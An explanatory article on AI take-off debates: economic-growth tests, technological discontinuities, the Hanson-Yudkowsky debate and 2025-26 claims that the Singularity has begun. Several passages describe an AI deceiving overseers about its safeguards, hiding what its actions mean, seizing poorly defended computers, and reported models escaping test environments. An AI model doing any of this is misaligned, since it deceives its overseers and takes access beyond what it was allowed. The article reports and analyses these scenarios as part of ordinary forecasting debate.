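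A "slow" take-off in this sense would still be the fastest growth in history. It would come close to the researcher Ajeya Cotra's threshold for transformative AI, which she defined as AI that makes world output grow by roughly 20–30% a year, according to Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
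| About 18 to 23 years | 3–4% | World economy in 2021 |
| 8 years | 9% | Christiano's earlier pair |
| 4 years | 19% | Christiano's test |
| 2.6 to 3.8 years | 20–30% | Cotra's transformative AI |
| 2 years | 41% | Christiano's earlier pair |
| 1 year | 100% | Christiano's test |

Two invented series show how the test works. In both, the part of the economy that does not use AI starts at 100 and grows by 3% a year. AI output triples each year in the first series and grows tenfold in the second.

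| Year | Total output, AI triples yearly | Growth in the year | Total output, AI grows tenfold yearly | Growth in the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101 | – | 100 | – |
| 1 | 107 | 6% | 103 | 3% |
| 2 | 118 | 10% | 106 | 3% |
| 3 | 146 | 23% | 111 | 4% |
| 4 | 223 | 52% | 127 | 14% |
| 5 | 446 | 100% | 256 | 102% |

The first series passes because output more than doubles in the four years up to year 4 before doubling within a single year. The second fails because output rises by only about a quarter in those four years.

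In both series, AI itself grows by a constant factor every year. The forum post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* objects to the test because AI can improve gradually like this and still hardly affect total output until just before it dominates the economy. A reader's comment on the post calculates that, if AI is a perfect substitute for human work, the economy passes the test when AI's output grows by less than about a factor of three each year. In the example above, the threshold is about 3.2 because the rest of the economy is growing too.

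The test is passed as soon as world output has doubled in four years with no earlier one-year doubling, even if the most powerful AI is still to come. Nobody can establish a failure until output has doubled in a single year, which would be late for a warning. The version that uses eight-year and two-year doublings would give an earlier indication, because these correspond to annual growth of 9% and 41%.

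Kokotajlo applied the test to the past by stretching both intervals. For every doubling of world output, he asked whether an earlier doubling had taken no more than four times as long. The Industrial Revolution passes because growth moved through intermediate speeds. The beginning of farming fails because output doubled in the 1,000 years from 4000 BC, although no earlier doubling had taken 4,000 years or less. The period from 10,000 to 4000 BC probably fails too, because output doubled in those 6,000 years with no sign of an earlier doubling that took 24,000 years or less.

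This agrees with Hanson's finding that the first switch was sharp and the second gradual, but both studies rely mainly on De Long's estimates, so they are not independent. Hanson counts both switches as singularities, and only one was slow by Christiano's test. Expecting a new growth mode therefore does not imply either a slow or a fast take-off.

### Nordhaus's six tests

Christiano's test is met only when economic growth is several times faster than today's. The economist William Nordhaus looked for earlier signs in ordinary economic statistics in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, a paper he circulated in 2015 and published in final form in 2021. A revision (Nordhaus 2017) defines the Singularity as the crossing of a boundary after which advances in information technology make economic growth rise rapidly. It also uses the word for the point at which superintelligent computers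 make people economically superfluous, and for growth without any upper bound. These are separate claims, since growth could rise sharply while people still had jobs.

Nordhaus argued that cheap computing does not lead to fast growth on its own, because the economy also needs labour, energy and materials. The outcome depends on how easily information can replace everything else, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. Suppose computing becomes 10% cheaper relative to labour. If the elasticity is 1.25, businesses use about 14% more computing for each hour of labour, and their spending on computing rises by about 3% relative to wages. If it is 0.8, they use about 9% more, and their relative spending falls by about 2%.

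When the elasticity is above 1, the fast-improving input takes up more and more of the economy and pulls the growth rate up. In one of Nordhaus's simulations, which Hanson describes in *Failed Singularity Model*, capital improves by 10% a year, the number of workers is fixed and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth accelerates even though the pace of innovation never changes. When the elasticity is below 1, slow-improving inputs take up more and more of the spending, and further progress in computing eventually makes almost no difference.

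Consumers' choices matter in a similar way. Nordhaus compared prices and spending for 89 kinds of consumer goods and services from 1929 to 2012. Spending tended to shift towards those whose prices rose relative to the rest, so the sectors with the fastest progress were not coming to dominate consumer spending.

For production, he proposed six signs that a singularity was approaching:

1. Capital, which includes machines and software, can readily replace labour.
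2. Productivity growth is rising.
3. Capital's share of national income is rising.
4. The stock of capital is rising relative to output, perhaps at an increasing rate.
5. Information technology makes up a rising share of capital.
6. A rising amount of productivity growth is missing from the standard accounts.

Nordhaus concluded that the Singularity was not near, which the forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?* takes to mean not before 2100. Productivity growth was slowing when it should have been speeding up, and the stock of capital was slowly falling relative to output. Information technology's share of capital was rising, but too slowly to become dominant within a century. By Hanson's count, four of Nordhaus's six predictions had the wrong sign.

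These results describe the American economy before ChatGPT, and Nordhaus did not mean them to be final. He hoped his tests would become a "running scoreboard" of whether growth was stagnating, steady or accelerating.

### Stanford's Takeoff Tracker

A research group at Stanford University now keeps such a scoreboard, the Takeoff Tracker. It follows 12 indicators for the United States and updates them monthly. The group defines take-off as explosive growth driven by AI, in which capital replaces labour so well that building more capital is enough to keep the economy growing.

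*Tracking the economic singularity*, from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, uses only three of Nordhaus's tests: productivity growth, capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital. The lab dropped the first test, which measures how well capital replaces labour, because consistent, up-to-date estimates are hard to produce. It dropped the sixth, which covers productivity growth missing from the standard accounts, because such growth is by definition hard to find in regular statistics, though the lab hopes to add a measure later.

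It dropped the fourth because the ratio of capital to output could move either way. Companies might build a lot of equipment before automation raised output much, which would push the ratio up. Once automation was far advanced, each machine would produce more and more, which would push it down. If this is right, the falling ratio that Nordhaus found was weaker evidence against a singularity than he thought.

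The group added interest rates, energy use and several other indicators. Interest rates should rise because people have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer soon, so borrowers have to offer them more. Two of the new indicators measure the share of spending on a product, across its whole supply chain, that goes to the owners of capital instead of to workers. A share of 100% would mean that the product, and the machines that make it, were made without human labour.

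Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) reports that in May 2026 seven indicators were neutral, three showed mild evidence of take-off and two showed strong evidence.

| Indicator | Grade |
|---|---|
| Growth of output | Neutral |
| Growth of total factor productivity (output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain) | Neutral |
| Growth of output per hour of work | Neutral |
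| Ten-year interest rate after inflation | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income | Strong |
| Capital's share of spending on electronics, through the supply chain | Neutral |
| The same share in whichever industry has the highest | Neutral |
| Information-processing equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild |
| Software as a share of software and research assets | Mild |
| Software and research as a share of all business assets except housing | Strong |
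| Growth of energy use | Neutral |
| Growth of electricity generation | Mild |

The group does not regard this as decisive evidence of take-off. Its grades come from comparing each indicator with what chance might have produced:

1. It fits a straight-line trend to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and measures how far the indicator tends to stray from the line and for how long.
2. It simulates many possible histories with the same kind of fluctuations, but holds the trend flat from 2010 onwards.
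3. It compares the indicator's average over the past year with the simulations. At or above the 95th percentile the evidence is strong, and from the 80th to the 95th it is mild. At or below the 20th it is contradictory, and anything else is neutral.

Because of the second step, a long-running trend can count as strong evidence. Suppose a share was 20% in 1997 and has risen by half a percentage point every year since, reaching 26.5% in 2010 and 34.5% in 2026. The simulations centre on 26.5%, and if 95% of them stay below 30%, the grade is "strong", even though the share has risen at the same rate for 29 years. The group chose this deliberately, to treat a trend's persistence as evidence and to require indicators that had been falling to recover before they could count in favour of take-off.

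This is defensible, since an economic take-off might well begin with capital slowly replacing labour. But both "strong" grades in May went to indicators that the group describes as continuing their historical upward trend. Those indicators would probably have been graded strong without any recent progress in AI, so they are poor evidence that something changed in the 2020s.

Five of the 12 indicators have mild or strong grades, whereas two or three would have reached the 80th percentile by chance if all 12 had only fluctuated around their 2010 levels. But the indicators are related (two of them include the value of software, for example), so the five are not separate pieces of evidence. Four of the five concern who receives income or what kinds of assets businesses own, and the fifth is a slight rise in the growth of electricity generation. The three indicators that measure growth in output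 and productivity, which a take-off is supposed to change, are all neutral.

### Does output measure the right thing?

Kokotajlo has argued that economic growth is a poor measure of take-off. He cares most about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to prevent a disaster caused by AI, and this could come before growth speeds up. Accelerating the world economy takes years because companies have to design products, build factories and win customers. An AI with the wrong aims might reach the point of no return just by persuading the people in charge that its safeguards were working.

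Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled much of the Americas and dominated the oceans, while world output still seemed to be on its old trend. Output figures for the leading countries would have shown a change sooner than the world total, and he accepts that they are the better measure.

An abrupt take-off can also count as slow under Christiano's test. Kokotajlo imagines an AI clever enough to outmanoeuvre its opponents but so expensive to run, at $10,000 for each hour of thought, that few businesses can use it. The decisive change happens abruptly, but the economy speeds up slowly as costs fall, so world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one.

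Regulation could also keep AI from raising measured output. In the 2021 debate, Yudkowsky said he expected world GDP to stay on trend until AI abruptly ended the world. He said scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, and most of the remaining time went on getting permission to sell it. A company about to build a world-ending AI might have the technology for a true self-driving car and still be years from approval. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"*, another forum post, concludes that people need a separate term for a period when AI tools are very strong but do not make everybody rich.

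Prices also make it harder to measure take-off by economic growth. Suppose AI makes half of the things people buy almost free and leaves the price of the other half unchanged. The same basket of goods then costs about half as much, so on a simple measure people are about twice as well off. That figure is almost the same whether the first half became ten thousand or a million times cheaper.

Christiano thought the obstacles were smaller than Yudkowsky did. He expected AI to improve factories, robots, solar panels and computer chips, and thought it unlikely that every country would refuse to build them. He also expected any AI that could end the world to come after earlier AIs that had earned a great deal of money. He defended money as the only general way to judge whether a development is a big deal that people care about. Governments also publish output figures and calculate them by known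 rules, whereas outsiders rely on AI companies for much of what they know about the newest systems.

Yudkowsky had no better measure. When Christiano asked whether one could measure how fast AI was improving, Yudkowsky replied that he did not know what would go on the vertical axis of the graph. A commenter on the post about extreme GDP growth similarly asked which statistic would have shown computers replacing typists. A count of typists would have shown it, but someone would have had to know beforehand to count them.

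Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed on a sign that would support Christiano's view. Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky said that such growth would look like the beginning of what Christiano had predicted, if it happened because AI was in use everywhere and was not just a rebound after a pandemic. They could not find a comparable sign for Yudkowsky's view that growth stays ordinary until the end. Christiano also expects ordinary growth until AI becomes important enough to raise it, so the neutral grades for output and productivity in May 2026 are compatible with both views.

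## Take-off as smooth or abrupt, concentrated or spread out

Christiano and Yudkowsky's argument about economic growth stemmed from a disagreement over whether the abilities of AI would jump. "Hard" often describes a take-off with a large jump above the earlier trend, and "soft" a continuous one. Other authors use the same words for concentration, calling a take-off hard if one project pulls far ahead of everyone else and soft if many advance together.

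How suddenly AI advances and how widely its benefits are spread are separate questions, though they are easily confused. Gradual progress can leave one company dominant if it grows a little faster than its rivals every year, and a sudden discovery can help everyone at once if the discoverers publish it. In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether AI would "go foom", a nickname for an intelligence explosion. A blogger at Econlib (2013) sided with Hanson and treated the two questions together, writing that any superintelligence would arrive in a "gradual and decentralized manner", without a sudden foom that gave the first project a dramatic advantage.

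### Counting a jump in years

A take-off is "continuous" in this debate if AI progress does not rise far above the level people would have expected from the earlier trend. This differs from the mathematical meaning. Issawiki's *Continuous takeoff*, an entry in an online wiki, points out that a continuous function can describe even a hard take-off. If an AI improves a thousandfold in an hour, its progress may still look smooth from one second to the next.

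AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures such jumps by how many years earlier a technology reached its new level than it would have on the old trend. In the paper's example, a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been improving by 2 units a year. A new invention then takes it to 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only 5, so the jump is 95 years. Jumps of 10 to 100 years count as moderate, and bigger ones as large. A jump is "robust" if the old trend was clear enough that the new figure obviously departs from it.

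Measuring jumps in years lets researchers compare ships with explosives, but the result depends on which curve they fit to the earlier data. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and shipbuilders took about forty years to build a larger one. Compared with an exponential trend fitted to British warships, it was about 400 years early. However, a curve with a finite-time singularity fits the warships' sizes better, and that curve reaches infinity in the late 1860s. By that standard the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early, and it could hardly have been earlier because the curve reaches infinity so soon afterwards. Two people who disagree about whether AI is growing exponentially or faster may therefore also disagree about whether it has jumped.

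### Jumps in past technologies

AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the strength of chess programs.

| | All jumps | Robust jumps only |
|---|---|---|
| Number of jumps of 10 years or more | 88 | 20 |
| Number of jumps of 100 years or more | 39 | 14 |
| Trends with a jump of 10 years or more | 20 of 38 | 16 of 38 |
| Trends with a jump of 100 years or more | 15 of 38 | 12 of 38 |

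Ten events caused the 14 robust jumps of a century or more. The researchers had picked trends they thought likely to contain jumps, so jumps are probably rarer in similar technologies overall. Even in this sample, large robust jumps contributed only about 14% of an average trend's total progress.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the George Washington Bridge and nuclear weapons. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a jump equal to roughly 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. But AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. Similarly, the 1858 telegraph cable carried short messages far faster than any ship, but it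 transmitted so slowly that a ship would have been quicker for messages of more than about 1,400 words.

Jumps were most common in features that are not the main point of a product, such as the size of a ship. AI Impacts counted 4.6 jumps per trend for these features but only 0.3 for measures of how well a product does its main job, and no jumps in those measures were large. This is some reason to expect smooth progress in the abilities that AI companies care about most, though only six trends measured this kind of performance. Two of the 38 trends concerned AI. The ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018 contain no jump of ten years or more. The error rates in an image-recognition contest that the neural network AlexNet won in 2012 don't either, but the trend before AlexNet was only two years long.

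Smooth progress can still cause a jump. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner, a jump equal to 351 years of progress at the previous rate. Aircraft had been getting steadily faster and flying further since 1903, but their speed didn't affect the Atlantic record until one could fly the whole distance. Grace calculates that if the Wright brothers' first aeroplane had had the range to cross, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships.

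AI could cross a similar threshold in reliability. Suppose a project has 1,000 steps, and one uncorrected mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time almost never finishes. At 99.9% it finishes 37% of the time, and at 99.99% it finishes 90% of the time. These are two ordinary improvements in the rate of mistakes per step, but a customer who looks only at finished projects would see a useless system become a good one.

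### Does slightly worse AI come first?

Christiano set out the best-known case for a continuous take-off in the 2018 essay that contains his doubling test. In 2021 Yudkowsky answered it passage by passage, in the exchange that Yudkowsky and Christiano published. The argument has three steps:

1. Before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one.
2. The slightly worse AI would already transform the world, with economic growth almost as fast and military power almost as great.
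3. The most powerful AI will therefore arrive in a world that AI has already changed.

The first step relies on competition. If many people want a technology and a slightly worse version is easier to make, somebody will usually make that version first. Christiano therefore expected economic growth to pass through 30% a year on its way from 3% to 3,000%.

Yudkowsky granted the first step in some sense but rejected the second. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it was almost able to do so, but it was no use as a source of power. The Wright brothers' prototypes were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. He also imagined an AI that could hide 95% of what its actions meant. It would do nothing suspicious, because its operators might notice the other 5%. A slightly better AI that could hide everything might act at once, so a small gain in ability would completely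 change its behaviour.

His main example was human intelligence. Chimpanzees have perhaps 95% of what makes a human brain work, but they have had far less than 10% of the human effect on the world. Christiano answered that evolution had never selected chimpanzees for usefulness. It selected for survival and reproduction, and the ability to build a power station appeared suddenly as a side effect. AI companies work directly on usefulness, so it should improve more smoothly.

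Yudkowsky replied that this explains why evolution found the leap by accident but does not show that AI developers will avoid it. Brains that had evolved for chipping stone axes and outwitting other people turned out to be general enough for nuclear physics. Relatively small changes to a design can evidently add abilities in many fields at once, and AI developers might find such a change too. He accepted that current training methods, which adjust a network little by little on huge amounts of data, lead somewhat more gradually through weaker forms of general ability.

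The history of technology gives each of them some support. A technology's main performance measures rarely jump, as Christiano would expect, but the Atlantic flight shows that a threshold can turn steady progress into a sudden change in what people can do. Aircraft also support Christiano's second step. The plane that made the crossing was a modified bomber, so people had already found an important use for aircraft that could not cross an ocean. Much therefore depends on how useful AI is just short of the threshold. A system that finishes 37% of its projects is valuable if someone can easily check which ones succeeded, and much less valuable if every failure is a disaster.

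### Short and abrupt are different things

Someone who expects a continuous take-off may still expect it to be quick. Suppose that, on an invented scale, AI's capability has to double ten times, or grow about 1,000-fold, to go from human level to superintelligence. The table gives four ways this could happen.

| | No jump above the trend | A large jump above the trend |
|---|---|---|
| **Short** | AI has been doubling in ability every month for years and keeps doing so. Take-off lasts ten months. | AI has been doubling every three years. One new system is 1,000 times as capable as the last and arrives within a week, a jump of about 30 years. |
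| **Long** | AI has been doubling every three years and keeps doing so. Take-off lasts 30 years. | AI has been doubling every three years. One new system is suddenly 32 times as capable, a jump of 15 years. Progress then returns to its old pace, and take-off lasts another 15 years. |

A take-off can also start smoothly and become abrupt. Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff* describes smooth progress until AI nears human level and passes some threshold, then an explosion. It quotes the researcher Eric Drexler, who thinks any fast take-off would probably begin in a world already far into a slow one. Christiano could then be right about the years before the threshold even if Yudkowsky is right about the days after it.

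In 2024 Raymond Arnold, who helps to run LessWrong, complained that people still used "slow take-off" for something that might be faster than a "fast" one. When he first heard the phrase, he assumed it meant a take-off that took more calendar time. But Christiano used it to mean a smooth take-off, and Arnold thought smooth progress might well reach superintelligence sooner. If AI improves gradually, companies can use each version to help build the next, whereas in an abrupt take-off AI may contribute little to AI research until close to the end.

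Christiano had made a similar point in 2021, writing that slow take-off means AI affects the world sooner. Yudkowsky agreed that the effects would come sooner relative to the arrival of superintelligence, but objected that people who expect a slow take-off usually expect those effects at a later date. Both can be right, because one claim is about the order of events and the other is about their dates.

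Arnold feared that politicians who heard "slow" would think they had plenty of time. He proposed "smooth" and "sharp", or else the older "soft" and "hard". He thought "continuous" and "discontinuous" were accurate but had too many syllables to catch on. "Smooth" and "sharp" avoid the confusion about when take-off will happen, but "soft" and "hard" seem poor replacements because they also refer to how long take-off lasts and how concentrated it is.

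Some readers wanted to replace the labels with numbers. One expected successive stages to take 1.5, 1 and 0.5 years, which is clearer than any adjective if the stages are defined. Another found all the pairs of words too abstract and said the main difference was whether the take-off would happen within a single AI, project, company or country, or across many. That is a good reason to discuss concentration, but it cannot replace the question of whether progress will come in jumps. A city council preparing for sudden unemployment needs to know how abruptly AI will improve, even if it does not care which company is ahead.

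### One project or many: the 2008 debate

Concentration was central to the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, whose blog posts are collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, whose staff make tools that help them make better tools. UberTool plans to keep the best ones secret and improve them until it can enter almost any industry and undercut everyone in it. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success.

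Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, who argued in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents. The team had a long head start on one of the century's most powerful technologies and was using its own tools to improve them. Yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of makers and users.

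Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far one competitor can pull ahead. The lead grows if success depends on a few crucial choices or if each win makes the next one easier, and it shrinks if rivals can find out what the leader is doing or if the leader has to buy from them. He accepted that early life on Earth left no trace of any competitor, but farming and industry spread much more evenly. He thought this was mainly because information leaked more easily, and he expected it to leak in future too.

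Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's work had too weak a feedback loop to be a fair comparison. He likened it to buying one bond for $10,000 and spending the $500 it pays each year. The buyer's income rises once and then stays the same. To make it grow exponentially, the buyer would have to keep investing the payments in more bonds.

Yudkowsky proposed a thought experiment to test how strong such a loop is. Today's chip designers are given computers from ten years in the future, sealed so that they reveal nothing about how they work. He guessed that the designers would then double their chips' power every 17 months instead of every 18. If the designers were themselves programs running on those chips, chips six doublings ahead would speed up their progress 64-fold. He argued that an AI able to redesign itself would be closer to the second case. Natural selection and human culture had made improvements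 without much changing the process that produced them, but this AI would improve that process too.

Yudkowsky concluded in *Hard Takeoff* (2008), one of the posts in the debate, that self-improvement would either die out or explode. Steady growth at a pace that people could follow would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, and he called this narrow target the "soft takeoff keyhole". A reader objected that Yudkowsky could not rule out a six-month take-off, because he had disclaimed any ability to predict the course of a take-off in numbers. Yudkowsky answered that astronomers can estimate the size of the region an asteroid must pass through to hit the Earth without knowing the asteroid's exact path.

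Steady exponential growth may be possible across a wider range of returns than he thought. As the six-month chip factory example showed, a minimum generation time can turn an explosion into steady exponential growth. But if that minimum is an hour, growth could be steady and still far too fast for people to follow.

An explosion would not by itself put one project in charge. Hanson complained early on that Yudkowsky had a theory of growth but had not said what it implied about inequality between competitors. Suppose one project is always three months ahead of the next. If AI doubles in ability every year, the leader's AI is about 19% more capable than its rival's. If AI doubles every week, the leader's is about 8,000 times as capable. But if the rival can copy each advance within a week, the leader's AI is never more than twice as capable. Fast growth favours concentration only if information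 leaks slowly compared with the doubling time.

Yudkowsky gave several reasons why a leading AI might keep its lead. It could take over poorly defended computers on the internet and defend them against other AIs. He imagined a system running on 1,000 processors that would need fifty years to finish the improvements it had planned. With 10,000 times the computing power, it might work ten times as fast and finish in five years, even without counting gains from the improvements building on one another. Competing AIs might also have very different designs and aims, which would give them less reason to share discoveries than Engelbart had. He also doubted that many small minds could match one large one, since four chimpanzees cannot do the work of one person even though a human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's.

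The comparison with chimpanzees is weaker when every competitor is already highly intelligent. Stealing computers works best for the first AI to try it, and the scenario assumes that defenders have no comparable AI. If progress is continuous, defenders probably will have one, because the second-best system will be almost as good as the best. Continuity therefore supports Hanson's case, though he could also be right in a world with sudden jumps if everyone heard about each breakthrough quickly.

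### One future, several labels

Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI forecasting, found that people who argued about "slow" and "fast" take-off often meant something quite different from what he had supposed. His *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020) catalogues the meanings he had come across, including those of Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Christiano, and one from Tobias Baumann based on how quickly autonomous AI systems increase their share of the world's economic activity. Barnett called a take-off continuous if AI develops roughly as one would expect from past progress.

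People can agree on the facts of a take-off and disagree on what to call it. In one hypothetical future, dozens of companies improve AI along a steady trend, and none is ever more than a few weeks ahead. World output doubles over four years and later doubles in one year. AI goes from human level to superintelligence in eight months.

| Whose definition | What decides the label | Label |
|---|---|---|
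| Yudkowsky, in 2008 | No single AI outstrips the rest of the world | Soft |
| Barnett | AI stays on its earlier trend | Continuous |
| Christiano | A four-year doubling of output comes before a one-year doubling | Slow |
| Bostrom | The transition takes eight months | Moderate |
| LessWrong's wiki | The transition takes eight months | Hard |

Two people could agree about every event in this take-off and still disagree about whether it was hard, if one used the LessWrong wiki's definition and the other used Yudkowsky's.

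Two people can both predict a "slow" take-off and expect very different futures. Barnett puts "slow" in quotation marks when applying it to Hanson's view, because Hanson expects the economy to double within months. In a later statement that *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes, Hanson put the transition to this faster growth some time in the next few centuries and expected it to last roughly a decade. Someone who thinks AI will never raise growth much might also say that take-off will be slow, but Barnett calls that view "no take-off".

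Barnett also saw a problem with his own definition, because whether the Industrial Revolution or AI counts as continuous depends on how far back the trend begins. Technology advanced much faster in the nineteenth century than in the eighteenth, so someone extrapolating from 1700 to 1800 would have badly underestimated progress over the next hundred years.

### AI progress in 2025 and 2026

Christiano and Yudkowsky managed to find one near-term event on which they disagreed. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records their predictions about the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. Christiano gave an AI an 8% chance of reaching gold-medal standard by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. In November 2021, Christiano's median guess was that after five years computers would solve about 10% of the olympiad's shortlisted problems, excluding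 some of the easier types.

On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Math Olympiad under the same rules as the human contestants (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). This is modest evidence in Yudkowsky's favour. He had thought the event about twice as likely as Christiano had, so someone who began by trusting them equally should now give Yudkowsky a two-in-three chance of being the better guide.

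The result also does not show a jump. It came earlier than Christiano expected, but that does not mean it broke from the trend, which he had said was hard to extend so far ahead. *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025) quotes the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who presented the result as the next in a regular series. He ranked four sets of problems, which AI had mastered in turn, by how long they take the best human solvers: about 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 minutes. The steps are equal on a logarithmic scale, but Wei gave no dates for them, so nobody can use them to calculate how many years early the last one came.

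Even with dates, AI Impacts' thresholds would help little here. Suppose AI had been advancing one tenfold step a year. A ten-year jump would then take it from problems that need 10 minutes to problems that need about 190,000 years. An overnight jump of two steps would be astonishing, yet it would count as only two years. On a trend this fast, almost any advance would count as continuous under a ten-year threshold. A threshold of a year or less would be more informative, but only if the measurements were precise enough.

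At present, measurements of AI progress are often too imprecise to show whether it is smooth or abrupt. Yudkowsky tests the feedback loop by the speed-up that better tools give to the people who make them. For software engineers, the evidence Kokotajlo considered in 2026 puts that speed-up anywhere from 1.04-fold to fourfold. At the pace he estimates, those figures are about two and a half years of progress apart, so a one-year jump could go undetected.

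The evidence on concentration is clearer. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind also reached gold-medal standard that year, using a somewhat different approach, and announced it on the Monday after OpenAI did. Two companies reaching the same standard within days of each other is closer to Hanson's picture than to a single project leaving the rest behind, although Hanson's community of toolmakers was much larger than two. But AI was then taking months to improve noticeably, and a lead of a few days would matter much more if AI were doubling in ability every day.

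## Claims that the Singularity has begun, and what each speaker means

A month before two companies reached gold-medal standard at the olympiad, Altman wrote in his blog post *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started". During 2026, Musk, Hassabis, Clark and the founders of Stripe made announcements of their own, and Altman made another. Most of them didn't define the Singularity, but their reasons and descriptions usually show roughly what they meant. They meant such different things that one claim can be true and another false.

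### Altman: an event horizon on a smooth curve

In his June 2025 essay, Altman wrote that "the singularity happens bit by bit". He said people are amazed that a computer can write a beautiful paragraph, then wonder when it will write a beautiful novel. In his view, each advance soon becomes routine. He described technological progress as "one smooth curve" that looks vertical ahead and flat behind from any point on it. He expected people in the 2030s to still love their families and swim in lakes, while intelligence and energy became abundant. This is a soft take-off in both senses, drawn out and smooth.

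Altman also wrote that humanity was "past the event horizon", which is harder to reconcile with a smooth exponential, because a horizon is a definite boundary and a smooth exponential has none. Marcus called the essay self-contradictory without saying where the contradiction lay, but this may be what he meant. Fortune took the horizon to be the point at which AI begins to improve itself, an explanation that Altman did not give. His next paragraphs suggest another reading. He wrote that the least likely part of the work was over, because the hard-won insights behind OpenAI's models GPT-4 and o3 would carry the field a long way. On that reading, being past the horizon means being bound to reach superintelligence, a forecast that only the arrival of superintelligence could confirm.

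Bostrom remarks that a traveller may cross a black hole's horizon without noticing. So if Altman is right about the horizon, an ordinary-looking year isn't evidence against his claim, though it doesn't support it either. Physicists can calculate the position of a black hole's horizon from its mass, whatever the traveller feels, but nobody has a similar calculation for AI.

In July 2026 Altman said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity", and added, "This is the moment" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). The word "moment" fits poorly with a process that happens bit by bit. By the essay's standard the remark was true, but it would also have been true in 2025 or 2020, since both years lie on the same smooth curve.

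The neuroscientist Anil Seth makes almost the same observation about exponentials but draws the opposite conclusion. In Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, he points out that an exponential curve looks steep ahead and flat behind from every point on it, so feeling that we have reached a critical point is no evidence that we have. Seth thinks people will be able to identify the Singularity only in hindsight.

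### Musk: superhuman at many things

Musk said in January 2026 that "we have entered the singularity" (Kahn, 2026, *Welcome to the singularity*) and repeated the claim in July. He gave what seems to be a reason in a post that Axios quoted in August: "AI is already superhuman at many things."

Computers outdid people at some things long before 2026. Calculators have been better at arithmetic for decades, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. Unless Musk says which things count, or how many, his threshold gives no reason to choose January 2026 over any other month. It also fits badly with his announcement in November that superintelligence had arrived. If it arrived then, the Singularity he announced in January began about ten months before superintelligence existed, so he cannot mean Vinge's event, the arrival of a superhuman mind. He may mean the approach to that event, but the approach has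 no obvious beginning.

Marcus judged the claims by Good's standard, on which a machine has to surpass people at everything. He used ten tasks from a bet he had made with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, including writing an Oscar-quality screenplay, drafting a persuasive legal brief without invented cases, and making a discovery worthy of a Nobel prize. In the summer, Marcus counted at most two that AI could do. That count may be too low now, because AI produced new mathematical results in the autumn, but Good's standard requires all ten and much more. Marcus also pointed to employers who had cut jobs because of AI and were quietly hiring again. This is evidence against the idea that AI can replace most workers, but it doesn't contradict what Musk actually said, because a system can be superhuman at many things and still fail at some part of nearly every job.

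Musk and others also cited incidents in the summer in which AI models got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. Brian Jackson of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a Singularity would require more than this, because AI would have to set its own goals and be able to sustain itself. Good's definition includes neither condition. A machine that designed a far better successor because its owners asked for one would still set off the intelligence explosion he described. Jackson and Musk therefore disagreed about the meaning of the word as well as the evidence.

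### Hassabis: the foothills of what?

Hassabis closed Google's developer conference in May by saying that humanity was at the "foothills of the singularity". A few hours later he said that he meant "the era that we're in", according to Semafor's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*. He felt this year was the beginning, because AI agents were starting to work and were speeding up parts of science and mathematics.

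He had defined the Singularity differently a few months before. According to the Korean outlet Digital Today, he told Bloomberg that it was another way of describing the arrival of full AGI, and that the technology was still far from that stage. Digital Today notes that this is not quite what Vinge or Kurzweil meant. It is a lower threshold than either of theirs, because Vinge's event requires a mind beyond the human level, and Kurzweil treats human-level AI as a precursor that comes some sixteen years earlier.

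The Singularity has already begun if it means the present era, but is still ahead if it means full AGI. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports that Hassabis expects AGI around 2030 and possibly in 2029. "Foothills" fits both meanings, since people can count foothills as part of the mountains or as the land in front of them. In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) transcribed, Hassabis said that people would realise ten years from now that they had been standing in the foothills. Like Seth, he leaves the judgement to hindsight.

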